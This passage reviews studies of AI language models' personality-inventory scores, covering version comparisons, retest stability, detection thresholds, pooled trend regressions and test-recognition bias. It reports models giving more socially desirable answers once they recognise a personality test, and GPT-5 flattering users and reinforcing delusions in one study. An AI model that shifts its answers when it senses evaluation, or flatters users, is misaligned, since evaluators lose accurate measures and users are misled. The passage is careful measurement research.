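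A score of zero for depression can also mean that a model declined to claim any mental state. When the researchers asked the models to explain their answers, one wrote that it had given a row of identical zeros because it lacked information and should not attribute a mental state without sufficient grounds. Fedorinina and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reveal how a model chose its answers, but this one is a reason not to read a zero as good health.

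The choice of inventory also affected which versions looked different. GPT-5.2-chat-latest, which OpenAI offers alongside GPT-5.2, had almost the same 16PF profile as GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. But the researchers singled out GPT-5.2-chat-latest and GPT-5.3-chat-latest for high resentment and suspicion on the hostility questionnaire.

Asking the models to answer as humans makes all these results harder to interpret. Many of the models' explanations describe a hypothetical, emotionally balanced person, so the scores may reflect how each version portrays a typical human. That portrayal could change without any change in how the model treats users.

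### Larger and smaller models of one generation

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) told nine models to answer as AI systems. They gave the models seven questionnaires, including the IPIP-50, five times each in Chinese and English. The six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite.

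The two Claude models had the most similar profiles of any pair in the study. The GPT models were broadly alike, while the Gemini models differed clearly from each other, notably in conscientiousness and emotional stability. Researchers who test a small model one year and a large one the next could mistake such a difference for the effect of an update.

The researchers tried each item up to five times and recorded a gap if no attempt produced a usable answer. Gaps made up 13.3% of all items and 27.4% of those on emotional stability. Gemini 2.5 Flash left 16.8% of items unanswered, compared with 1.9% for Flash-Lite, and GPT-5.4 left 10.9%, compared with 4.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. Both Claude models left about 3%.

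Skipped items can change a score even when the other answers stay the same, because Shao and colleagues averaged only the items that a model answered. Suppose a model scores 5 on eight emotional stability items and 2 on the other two, for an average of 4.4. If its successor skips four of the high-scoring items and answers the rest the same way, its average falls to 4.0, a drop of 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

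How often a model skips items depends heavily on the instructions. GPT-5.4 answered every item when Fedorinina and colleagues told it to answer as a human. Contreras asked models how well each statement described them, and no model refused more than 0.1% of items.

The profiles were nevertheless distinctive. A program trained on four of the five runs identified which of the nine models had produced the fifth with about 84% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. Programs given only the pattern of gaps still reached 67% to 78%. Questionnaires can therefore be used to tell models apart reliably, though this does not show that users would notice the differences.

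### Which version changes have inventory scores

The four studies above differ in what they can contribute to a history of one product.

| Study | Versions or models from one company | Inventory | Model answers as | Runs per model | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirakashi | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Sonnet 4 | BFI-44, English | Itself | 10 | All five trait scores |
| Fedorinina and colleagues | GPT-4.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, then Luna; separately, GPT-5.2-chat-latest, then 5.3-chat-latest | 11 inventories, Russian | A human | 6 or 9 | Mostly charts and descriptions |
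| Shao and colleagues | Same-generation pairs: Claude 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 | 7 inventories, Chinese and English | An AI system | 5 per language | Mostly charts and comparisons of profiles |
| Contreras | Same-generation groups: Claude 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 | BFI-44 and 300 new items, English | Itself | 30 | BFI scores relative to the other models |

The table contains one direct comparison between successive Claude versions. None of the four studies compared Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5, or Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6. Contreras included Haiku 4.5 alongside Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but these models differ in size.

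The OpenAI series is longer but omits the versions most relevant to users' complaints. None of the four studies tested GPT-4o before and after the sycophantic update of April 2025, or compared GPT-4o with GPT-5. GPT-4o-mini is a separate, smaller model, so its scores cannot substitute for GPT-4o's.

None of these studies includes both a Gemini version and its successor. The earlier study in *Information* compared two Gemini products on the same day, and *The Granularity Gap* (2026) covers Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 but measures sycophantic behaviour instead of inventory scores.

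### Differences within a product line and between companies

In Shirakashi's scores, the average absolute difference across the five traits is 0.39 between the two Claude models and 0.20 between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1. Across the 26 pairs of models from different companies, it also averages 0.39.

The update from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 changed the scores about as much as switching companies typically would. Of the 26 pairs of models from different companies, 15 had more similar scores than the two Claude models did. The two Claude models still showed some similarity, since the other 11 pairs all included a Claude model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the closest match to Claude Sonnet 4.

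Results from other studies are mixed. Differences on the 16PF were small from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 and then larger with Luna. On Contreras's own questionnaire, three companies' models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, had very similar profiles, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. But each profile has only five scores, so high correlations can easily arise by chance.

Even broad descriptions of a company's models may not stay accurate. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) describes ChatGPT as less conscientious than Grok and Gemini. In Shirakashi's data from the same year, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 scored at or within 0.01 of the maximum for conscientiousness, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two studies used different Big Five tests and may have used different versions of the models.

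Score differences within a product line range from almost none to about the average gap between companies. There are too few scores to establish whether differences are usually larger within a line or between companies. The scores are also only self-reports. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures traits in the models' output, found more variation within the ChatGPT line than within Claude or Gemini. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found only weak correlations between self-reported Big Five scores and behaviour during tasks.

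### Joining scores from different studies

Since there are so few direct comparisons, one could build a longer series by taking one version's score from each study. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on this method because it tested two models that Shirakashi also tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, with a different Big Five questionnaire, the NEO-FFI, and averaged five trials. The NEO-FFI has 12 items per trait, so trait scores run from 12 to 60 if each answer counts from 1 to 5, as the paper's maximum of 60 implies.

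GPT-4o-mini scored 44.7 for conscientiousness and 44.0 for agreeableness on the NEO-FFI. Rescaled to 0 to 100, these scores are 68 and 67, whereas the model scored 100 and 92 on the BFI-44. Comparing the two studies directly would make GPT-4o-mini appear to have lost 32 points of conscientiousness, twice as much as Claude lost in its update.

Subtracting a fixed amount from one test's scores would not make the two tests comparable, because the gap between them varies by model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80 for conscientiousness on the BFI-44 and roughly 71 to 79 on the NEO-FFI, a much smaller gap than GPT-4o-mini's. For neuroticism, the order of the models also changed. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest of Shirakashi's eight models but lowest in the study by Yu and colleagues, while GPT-4o-mini had the minimum possible score on the BFI-44 but at least 33 out of 100 on the NEO-FFI.

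The same mistake could create a false trend for Gemini. Yu and colleagues' conscientiousness score for Gemini 2.0 Flash converts to between 71 and 79, and Shirakashi's score for Gemini 2.5 Flash converts to 98. The apparent rise of around 20 points could come entirely from the change of test. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* also combines published scores from several tests, so its trends have a similar problem.

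Instructions and language can affect scores as much as the items do. Fedorinina and colleagues found high neuroticism in almost all their models, whereas Shirakashi's models averaged 1.25 out of 5 on that trait. Fedorinina and colleagues tested in Russian and asked the models to answer as a human would, while Shirakashi tested in English and asked the models about themselves. The two studies also used different inventories, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed.

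Using the same inventory makes two studies easier to compare, but does not make their scores fully comparable. Shirakashi and Contreras both gave the BFI-44 to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, nine months apart. Although the prompts differed, it was among the least agreeable and more neurotic models in both studies. But Contreras presents the scores relative to a different group of models, so a change in a model's position could reflect which other models were tested.

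Contreras has released the raw answers, so researchers could calculate ordinary BFI scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compare them with Shirakashi's for Claude Sonnet 4. They could use Llama 4 Maverick to estimate the effect of the different prompts, although that effect may not be the same for Claude. The comparison would still be weak for Extraversion, whose scale had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.17 across Contreras's 25 models. Its forward items averaged 3.89, compared with 3.26 for the reverse-keyed items after reversal, which is a sign of acquiescence. Lin points out that evidence of a test's reliability for one model version doesn't carry over to the next, so researchers need to recheck reliability for each version even if they use the same inventory throughout.

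## Retesting the same model over weeks and months

A score difference between two versions is evidence of change only if it is larger than the differences researchers get by testing one version twice. Three groups repeated inventories on early chat models and reached different conclusions. GPT-3.5 looked stable over four months in one study and variable over five and a half weeks in another, while GPT-4's answers often changed within five days. Much of the disagreement comes from how many runs each group averaged and whether it compared whole scores or single answers.

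### GPT-3.5 every two weeks

For *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues gave the BFI to GPT-3.5-Turbo every two weeks from mid-September 2023 to late January 2024. During that period, the model under that name changed from version 0613 to 1106. The paper reports each trait's overall average and the dates of its lowest and highest scores, but it shows the scores for each date only in a chart and gives no separate averages for the two versions.

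| Trait | Average | Lowest date | Highest date | Range | Range expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.12 | 4.01 | 4.23 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.12 | 4.00 | 4.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Extraversion | 3.68 | 3.60 | 3.79 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.20 | 4.11 | 4.37 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Neuroticism | 2.28 | 2.20 | 2.36 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The chance figures are calculated from the paper's standard deviations (0.17 to 0.28); the paper does not report them directly. The calculation assumes ten dates with ten runs each, which is roughly what the published p-values imply.

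Huang and colleagues tested stability by comparing each trait's scores on its lowest- and highest-scoring dates with its overall average. Nine of the ten comparisons showed no significant difference, and they concluded that the model updates had caused no variation. However, they did not directly compare versions 0613 and 1106 in this test, and failing to find a difference does not prove that there was none.

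The table still shows the most the update could have changed the scores. Every date's average falls within the range, so the two versions' averages cannot differ by more than the range, which is at most 0.28, or 7 points out of 100, for any trait. For four of the five traits, chance alone would produce a range about as large as the one observed.

The exception was agreeableness, which reached 4.37 on one date. This could be a real change, but the series contains about 50 averages (five traits on ten dates), and an outlier that strong would turn up by chance in as many as a quarter of such series.

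### Seven models, five days apart

In *Personality testing of large language models*, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024) gave the same tests twice, five days apart, to GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini and two open-weight models, Llama 3 and Mixtral. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and the others in June 2024. According to the researchers, none of the models was updated between the two tests. The prompt told each model to pretend to be a human.

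The six instruments had 21 scales in total. They included the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the BFI, and the HEXACO-100, which adds a sixth trait called honesty–humility. The others covered manipulative and callous traits, self-consciousness, impression management and political orientation.

The researchers measured stability by comparing the two answers to each item. They used weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for anything worse, and the intraclass correlation, which takes more account of how far apart the answers are. By intraclass correlation, Llama 3 was acceptably stable on 17 of the 21 scales, GPT-4o on 16 and GPT-3.5 on 14, but GPT-4 on only 6 and Gemini on 5.

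Agreeableness and conscientiousness scores on the BFI-2 were stable in every model except GPT-4. Scores on a scale of exaggerated competence and status were stable in all seven. Openness was stable in five models on the BFI-2 but only in GPT-3 on the HEXACO-100. Bodroža and colleagues suggest that models have to improvise on the HEXACO-100 because its items cover specific experiences, such as cleaning one's home.

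The published standard deviations also show how far each score moved, because they are consistent with a single run on each date. The changes in the OpenAI and Google models' BFI-2 scores are listed below in points out of 100, with kappa in brackets.

| Trait | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 10 (0.61) | 2 (0.91) | 2 (−0.17) | 4 (0.86) | 13 (0.35) |
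| Conscientiousness | 4 (0.86) | 8 (0.79) | 0 (−0.20) | 2 (0.94) | 19 (0.66) |
| Extraversion | 6 (0.73) | 2 (0.81) | 4 (−0.03) | 0 (0.74) | 8 (0.16) |
| Agreeableness | 2 (0.93) | 0 (1.00) | 13 (0.49) | 6 (0.93) | 8 (0.76) |
| Neuroticism | 13 (0.35) | 6 (0.85) | 0 (−0.23) | 15 (0.76) | 10 (0.37) |

A model's average score can stay the same while its answers to individual items change. GPT-4 averaged 3.67 for conscientiousness on both days, although its answers to the individual items agreed less than chance would predict. Some answers must have risen while others fell by the same total. Gemini's kappa was fairly good, but its conscientiousness score moved by 19 points in five days, more than Claude's did between 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.

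Kappa can also make a stable model look unstable. GPT-4o had a kappa of zero on the four altruism items of the HEXACO-100. Its average and standard deviation (4.88 and 0.18) are possible only if it scored 5 on all four items on one day, and 5 on three items and 4 on the fourth on the other day. Kappa is zero whenever all the answers on one of the days are the same, however closely the two days' answers match. The altruism results of GPT-4 and Llama 3 follow the same pattern, so these zeros are not evidence of instability.

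### A neuroticism score that never moved

Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, typed a battery of personality and reasoning tests into ChatGPT by hand, which took more than three hours each time. Speed gave GPT-3.5 the battery on 1, 2 and 9 June and 10 July 2023, and gave GPT-4 most of it once in July. Speed prompted the model to pretend that it was not an AI.

Speed found that most of GPT-3.5's BFI scores varied fairly widely, though they stayed within the normal range for men. Its self-esteem score was low on most dates but near the top of the average band on 9 June. Speed concluded that the model had no stable, human-like personality, but judged the variation by eye instead of calculating a measure of stability.

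Unlike its other trait scores, GPT-3.5's neuroticism score was exactly 3.25 on every date, although its answers to the items changed. It scored 3.25 again when Speed told it to adopt a negative persona, and so did GPT-4, xAI's Grok and a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 without the usual safety training. Speed could not explain the result and suggested that more observations might show whether it was a coincidence.

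A scoring error is more likely, such as a spreadsheet formula that kept reading the first set of answers. Even if each of the seven later sets had a one in four chance of matching the first, all seven would match only about once in 16,000 tries. The raw answers could settle the matter, but for now the constant total is poor evidence that neuroticism was stable.

Speed's clearest sign of an update was that the models began refusing the test, a change that comparing only completed questionnaires would have missed. On 12 June, GPT-3.5 answered all but one of the 567 items of the MMPI-2, a clinical inventory. When Speed tried to repeat the test on 28 July, the model began refusing to pretend, citing ethical concerns, and Speed gave up at item 190. On 4 August, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused the opening request. Speed suspected that OpenAI had restricted the models in the meantime.

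### Why the verdicts differ

The findings of Huang and colleagues and of Bodroža and colleagues differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both groups tested GPT-3.5 on the Big Five and found its scores fairly stable. In Bodroža's data, the model's kappas ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 and no trait moved by more than 8 points. Most of the instability that Bodroža and colleagues reported came from GPT-4, Gemini and the other inventories, which Huang and colleagues did not retest over time.

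The number of runs explains much of the rest. Agreeableness in the biweekly series had a standard deviation of 0.17. With that much variation, two single runs differ by 0.19 on average, or about 5 points out of 100, and one pair in 20 differs by more than 12 points. Two averages of ten runs each typically differ by only 1.5 points. Speed compared single runs, so GPT-3.5 could have looked more erratic there than in the biweekly series even if it behaved the same way in both.

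Human standards of reliability cannot show which verdict is right. Lin notes that the BFI-2 has a retest reliability of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks in people. That figure measures how well people keep their positions relative to one another, so it requires many respondents and is not comparable to a kappa calculated from one model's answers to the items. Lin also warns that a temperature of 0, which gives the most consistent answers, may be the setting least like ordinary use.

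### The smallest detectable change

Researchers can use retest variation to set a threshold for comparing versions. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of s from run to run, and each version takes the test n times, the standard error of the difference between the two versions' averages is s × √(2/n).

If nothing has changed, the measured difference will exceed 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time. But a real change of exactly that size would be missed half the time, because random variation is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, therefore uses 2.8 standard errors, the size of change that a test would detect 80% of the time:

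smallest detectable change = 2.8 × s × √(2/n).

For agreeableness in the biweekly series, s is 0.17. With ten runs per version, the standard error is 0.17 × √(2/10) = 0.076, and the smallest detectable change is 2.8 × 0.076 = 0.21, or about 5 points out of 100. The table gives results for other numbers of runs and for conscientiousness, which varied more.

| Runs per version | Agreeableness (s = 0.17) | Conscientiousness (s = 0.25) |
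|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 points | 25 points |
| 5 | 8 points | 11 points |
| 10 | 5 points | 8 points |
| 50 | 2 points | 4 points |
| 100 | 2 points | 2 points |

Halving the threshold takes four times as many runs. A study that runs each version once could miss a change of 15 points.

Shirakashi ran each Claude version ten times. If Claude's scores vary about as much as GPT-3.5's, the falls of 14 points in agreeableness and 15 in conscientiousness are far too large to be retest noise. The fall of 3.5 points in openness could be noise, since the threshold for that trait would be about 9 points. Passing the threshold rules out only random variation, so Claude's tendency to give milder answers could still explain the larger falls.

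The assumption about Claude matters because some models' scores vary much more than others'. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports a variance of 1.4 for GPT-4o's conscientiousness score and 14.6 for the neuroticism score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The two figures come from different versions of the questionnaire, but the gap is wide enough that researchers should measure s for each model they compare.

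Runs from a single day can also make s too small. Kaplan measured traits such as self-interest and acceptance of human oversight in two open-weight models and found that an unmodified model's results differed by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. Extra runs on one server would not remove that difference. Testing the old version on several dates would at least show how large such differences are.

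Kaplan also ran a "null test", sampling each model setup twice and checking that the difference was close to zero. On the self-interest questions, 2 of 40 setups showed a significant difference, the number expected by chance. Kaplan reviewed several earlier studies of changes in deployed models, and none reported the smallest change it could detect.

*Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) gave models personas, had them respond to life events, and measured how far their BFI scores moved. GPT-5.5's scores changed by an average of 0.100 after the model reflected on an event, and by 0.064 when nothing had happened between the two tests. Almost two-thirds of the apparent effect was therefore retest variation. That variation is only 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, but answers may vary more without an assigned persona.

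### Changes behind an unchanged name

Over longer periods, the company may also replace the model between sessions. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias for the GPT-5 version then in ChatGPT. They compared their results from early October 2025 with results that the SpiralBench project had collected in mid-August. In both sets, another model spent 20 turns playing a trusting user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and GPT-5 graded the replies.

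In August, harmful behaviours such as flattery and reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful ones such as pushing back by roughly ten to one. By October the balance had reversed. Human graders, who scored only the October conversations, also found more helpful behaviour (average intensity 5.05) than harmful behaviour (1.95). Results for another alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, stayed about the same, so a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal.

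This change is much larger than any in the biweekly GPT-3.5 series, and it happened in half the time. But Kirgis and colleagues measured behaviour and did not give the models a personality inventory, so it is unknown whether GPT-5's agreeableness score would also have changed between August and October.

Even a dated snapshot may change over time. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment in which gpt-4o-2024-08-06 evaluated AI agents. A score for how strongly the evaluator influenced the agents averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and model name were the same, and concluded that OpenAI must have changed the model without announcing it. Eight exact zeros could also come from a software fault, so this single case is weak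 evidence that snapshots are unreliable.

Researchers can check for an unannounced change to a model without repeating a questionnaire. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes requesting a single token (a word or part of a word) and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to possible choices over time. The researchers checked 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The method does not show whether a change affects personality, but it can show whether two questionnaire sessions probably used the same model. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year.

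## Pooled trends in trait scores from 2019 to 2025

In *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, Cadei and Internò pooled published Big Five scores from separate studies of 31 models, from Meta's BART (October 2019) to Zhipu's GLM4 (which they date to November 2024), and fitted a straight line to each trait against release date. Newer models scored as more conscientious, more agreeable and less neurotic. Much of that trend comes from comparing old base models with newer chat models, and it is weaker and uncertain among commercial chat models. Pooling scores from separate studies is also risky because different tests of one model can disagree by 30 points or more.

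### The regression

Cadei and Internò rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1. They then combined the traits (O for openness, C for conscientiousness and so on) into a social desirability bias (SDB) score:

SDB = [(O + C + A) − (N + E) + 2]/5.

Adding 2 and dividing by 5 keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model at the midpoint of every trait gets 0.5.

| Score | Change per year | p-value | Contribution to the SDB slope |
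|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.0316 | 0.04 | +0.0063 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.0773 | < 0.001 | +0.0155 |
| Extraversion | −0.0109 | 0.62 | +0.0022 |
| Agreeableness | +0.0576 | < 0.001 | +0.0115 |
| Neuroticism | −0.0554 | 0.004 | +0.0111 |
| SDB | +0.0466 | < 0.001 | +0.0466 |

The last column is each trait's slope divided by 5, with the sign reversed for neuroticism and extraversion. The five contributions add up to the SDB slope, so the composite is not separate evidence of a trend. Conscientiousness accounts for a third of that slope. Order and diligence have little to do with flattering users, so a model could gain SDB points just by describing itself as more thorough.

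The formula also treats extraversion as undesirable, although people usually prefer to appear extraverted. Counting it as desirable would lower the SDB slope only slightly, from 0.0466 to 0.0422, because extraversion barely changed across the 31 models. The choice matters more for some product lines.

### Early models with no personality to measure

The fitted SDB line starts at 0.488 in October 2019, almost exactly the score of a model with no tendencies. Four of the five oldest models are base models with no post-training. The three from before 2022 (BART, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo) account for 62% of the variation in release date, so they strongly influence the slope.

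BART's scores are probably meaningless. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, gave it a 120-item questionnaire, and its trait averages ranged from 2.17 for agreeableness to 4.00 for extraversion. On every trait, the standard deviation was the largest possible for that average, which means every scored answer was a 1 or a 5. A model would get this result by choosing "Very Accurate" for every item, so BART's scores may reflect only the mix of forward and reverse-keyed items, as text-davinci-001's probably did. The BART scores in Cadei and Internò's table differ and are mostly closer to the midpoint, but they come from the same research group's questionnaire and probably have the same problem. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the untuned models lacked stable personalities.

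Part of the upward trend may therefore come from models starting to respond to what the items mean, as text-davinci-003 seems to have done. That change is real, but it happened once and can't continue from one version of ChatGPT to the next.

### Four tests on one trend line

The kind of test also changed over time. All seven models dated before 2023 rated statements about themselves. Of the 24 later models, 15 took TRAIT, a test from *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024). TRAIT has 8,000 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 for each of the Big Five and three "dark" traits. Each question describes a situation, such as watching an emotional play with a reserved friend, and asks what the person should do. Two of the four options suggest a high level of the trait and two a low level. The score depends on the probability the model assigns to each option,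 so there is no agreement scale that the model could misuse.

A TRAIT score of 80 is not equivalent to a self-rating of 80. Li, Huang and colleagues (*Quantifying AI Psychology*, 2024) gave the BFI to Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and its conscientiousness score converts to 61 out of 100. On TRAIT, the base version of that model scored 86 and the chat version 89. This gap of at least 25 points is larger than the change in the fitted trend over three years.

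The mixture of tests does not fully explain these trends, however. Among the ten of the 31 models that took the BFI, conscientiousness still rises by about 6 points a year on a 0 to 100 scale, with or without GPT-3, the only base model in that group. The rise in agreeableness among the same ten models is less robust, dropping from 3.8 points a year to 0.8 when GPT-3 is excluded.

The release dates have errors too. The dataset dates the chat version of Llama 2 to January 2023, six months before its base model. It dates GLM4 to November 2024, although Yuan Li and colleagues had published the model's scores in June. It lists GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under their launch dates, November 2022 and March 2023, but their scores come from the 0613 snapshots, dated 13 June 2023. Errors of a few months hardly affect a five-year trend but can distort comparisons between neighbouring versions.

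The p-values are also too small, because the regression treats the 31 models as independent when several are variants of one another. For example, the dataset contains Llama 2 7B, its chat version and two models that another laboratory trained from it.

### What remains among chat models

Recalculating the slopes from Cadei and Internò's table shows how much they depend on the base models. The figures below are in points per year on a 0 to 100 scale and cover the three traits that account for four-fifths of the SDB trend.

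| Trait | All 31 models | 22 post-trained models | 7 proprietary chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | +7.7 | +6.6 | +3.6 |
| Agreeableness | +5.8 | +2.4 | −0.9 |
| Neuroticism | −5.5 | −1.6 | −4.0 |

The seven proprietary models are GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-turbo and GLM4. In the last two columns, only the conscientiousness slope for the 22 post-trained models differs significantly from zero. Seven models from two tests are too few to rule out a trend. The 95% interval for the seven proprietary models' conscientiousness slope runs from about −9 to +16 points a year, which includes both a decline and a rise twice as steep as the rise for all 31 models.

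Leaving out the base models reduces the agreeableness slope by more than half, as expected if post-training raises the score. On a single test, Lee and colleagues found that their post-trained models averaged 78 for agreeableness and 91 for conscientiousness, compared with 67 and 82 for the base models. A dataset that begins with base models and ends with chat models will show a rise even if scores stay the same across successive chat models.

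### Within one product line

The dataset includes only one Claude model and one Gemini model, so it can't show change between versions of either product. The OpenAI series is longer. Its first four scores come from *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, by Xingxuan Li and colleagues (2022), though Cadei and Internò attribute the scores to Yuan Li's group. Xingxuan Li's group gave each model the BFI one statement at a time, with the five answer options in every possible order, and averaged the results.

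A later study, *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 the BFI 20 times each. Cadei and Internò's dataset does not include these scores, but their formula works equally well on them. The trait scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Study | Model | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | SDB | SDB if extraversion is desirable |
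|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xingxuan Li and colleagues | GPT-3 (base) | 55 | 58 | 48 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| | text-davinci-003 | 60 | 72 | 46 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 66 | 76 | 48 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| | GPT-4 | 79 | 86 | 33 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| *Effects of personality steering* | GPT-3.5-turbo | 77 | 81 | 24 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| | GPT-4o | 78 | 82 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| | GPT-5 | 92 | 82 | 28 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

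The first series supports Cadei and Internò's claim because SDB rises at every step, including the two between post-trained models. Other studies only partly agree. In *Who is ChatGPT?* (2023), the converted conscientiousness score fell from 90 for text-davinci-003 to 83 for GPT-3.5-turbo, then rose to 93 for GPT-4. Lee and colleagues, however, found GPT-4 significantly more agreeable than GPT-3.5 on TRAIT. A habit of avoiding the ends of a rating scale cannot affect that test, which makes it more likely that the ten-point fall in Weber and colleagues' study came from milder answers.

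In the second series, the trend in SDB depends on how the formula treats extraversion. SDB rose from 0.71 to 0.77, partly because extraversion fell by 16 points between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. If extraversion counts as desirable, SDB ends where it began. Conscientiousness also rose by 14 points at GPT-5, which is far too big to be noise between runs. Agreeableness, the trait closest to what users mean by a flattering or warm model, moved by less than one point across three generations.

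The dataset also includes one clean comparison outside OpenAI. Lee and colleagues gave TRAIT to the small base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Agreeableness rose by 18 points between the base models, from 53 to 72, but by only 0.4 between the chat versions. Meta's post-training had already raised Llama 2's agreeableness to 76, so users of the two chat models would have seen little of that change.

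### Training for approval

Cadei and Internò propose that models are drifting towards telling people what they like to hear, for two reasons. Companies train models on human approval, which directly rewards agreeable answers. People then use those models to write text that ends up in the training data for the next generation. If the amount of purely human writing grows steadily while the amount of model-assisted writing multiplies with each generation, model-assisted writing will eventually dominate, and each new model will learn from the agreeable writing of the last.

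The regression does not test either mechanism because it includes no measure of how much human feedback or model-written text went into each model. Cadei and Internò acknowledge that the hypothesis remains conceptual and that undisclosed training details could confound the result. The rise between the two Llama base models fits the second mechanism, since those models had no approval training. However, Llama 3's higher score could also come from better comprehension of the questions.

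Evidence on the first mechanism is mixed. Lee and colleagues followed Llama 2 7B through two stages of post-training by another laboratory. Training on example answers raised agreeableness by 22.9 points and conscientiousness by 10.4. Training on preferences between answers then changed them by only +0.6 and −0.8. According to a classifier, the preference data contained almost equal numbers of high-trait and low-trait texts, which would explain the small effect. Companies that use less balanced preference data could see a larger effect.

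### Recognising the test

A rival explanation is that newer models are better at recognising personality tests and give socially desirable answers to them. If so, their scores could rise without any change in how they treat users. The main evidence comes from *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024).

Models answered a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items, with a new session for each batch. Larger batches gave a model more evidence that it was taking a personality test. The table shows GPT-4's average scores on the five-point scale, and the last column gives each shift in standard deviations of human scores.

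| Trait | 1 item at a time | 20 items at a time | Shift in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations. In Cadei and Internò's formula, a shift of this size would raise GPT-4's SDB from 0.57 to 0.70, as much as their trend rises in almost three years, even though the model and the items were the same. Extraversion rose along with the other favourable traits, which is another reason not to count it as undesirable.

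The bias was generally larger in newer models. Increasing the number of items from 1 to 10 shifted scores by 0.37 standard deviations for text-davinci-002, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 1.06 for GPT-4. The shift was 0.18 for Llama 2 and 0.98 for Llama 3. Claude 3 Haiku was an exception, with a shift of 0.29, smaller than that of the older GPT-3.5. After seeing five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5.

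Besides recognition, a lack of context could explain the shift. GPT-4's answers to single items were close to the midpoint, so they may have been neutral rather than more honest. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, raises this possibility after a similar experiment in which four models answered questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol and lifestyle while playing a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the models gave healthier answers when they saw all the items together. But GPT-4o mini reported more drinking, and the reasoning models' single-item answers about alcohol were well above the midpoint, so neutral answering can't explain the whole pattern.

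Salecha and colleagues have better evidence for recognition. When they told GPT-4 it was taking a Big Five survey and showed it a single item, its scores shifted about as much as they did with five items. Rewording the items made little difference. Replacing them all with reverse-keyed versions cut the bias by about half, so a tendency to agree may account for some of it.

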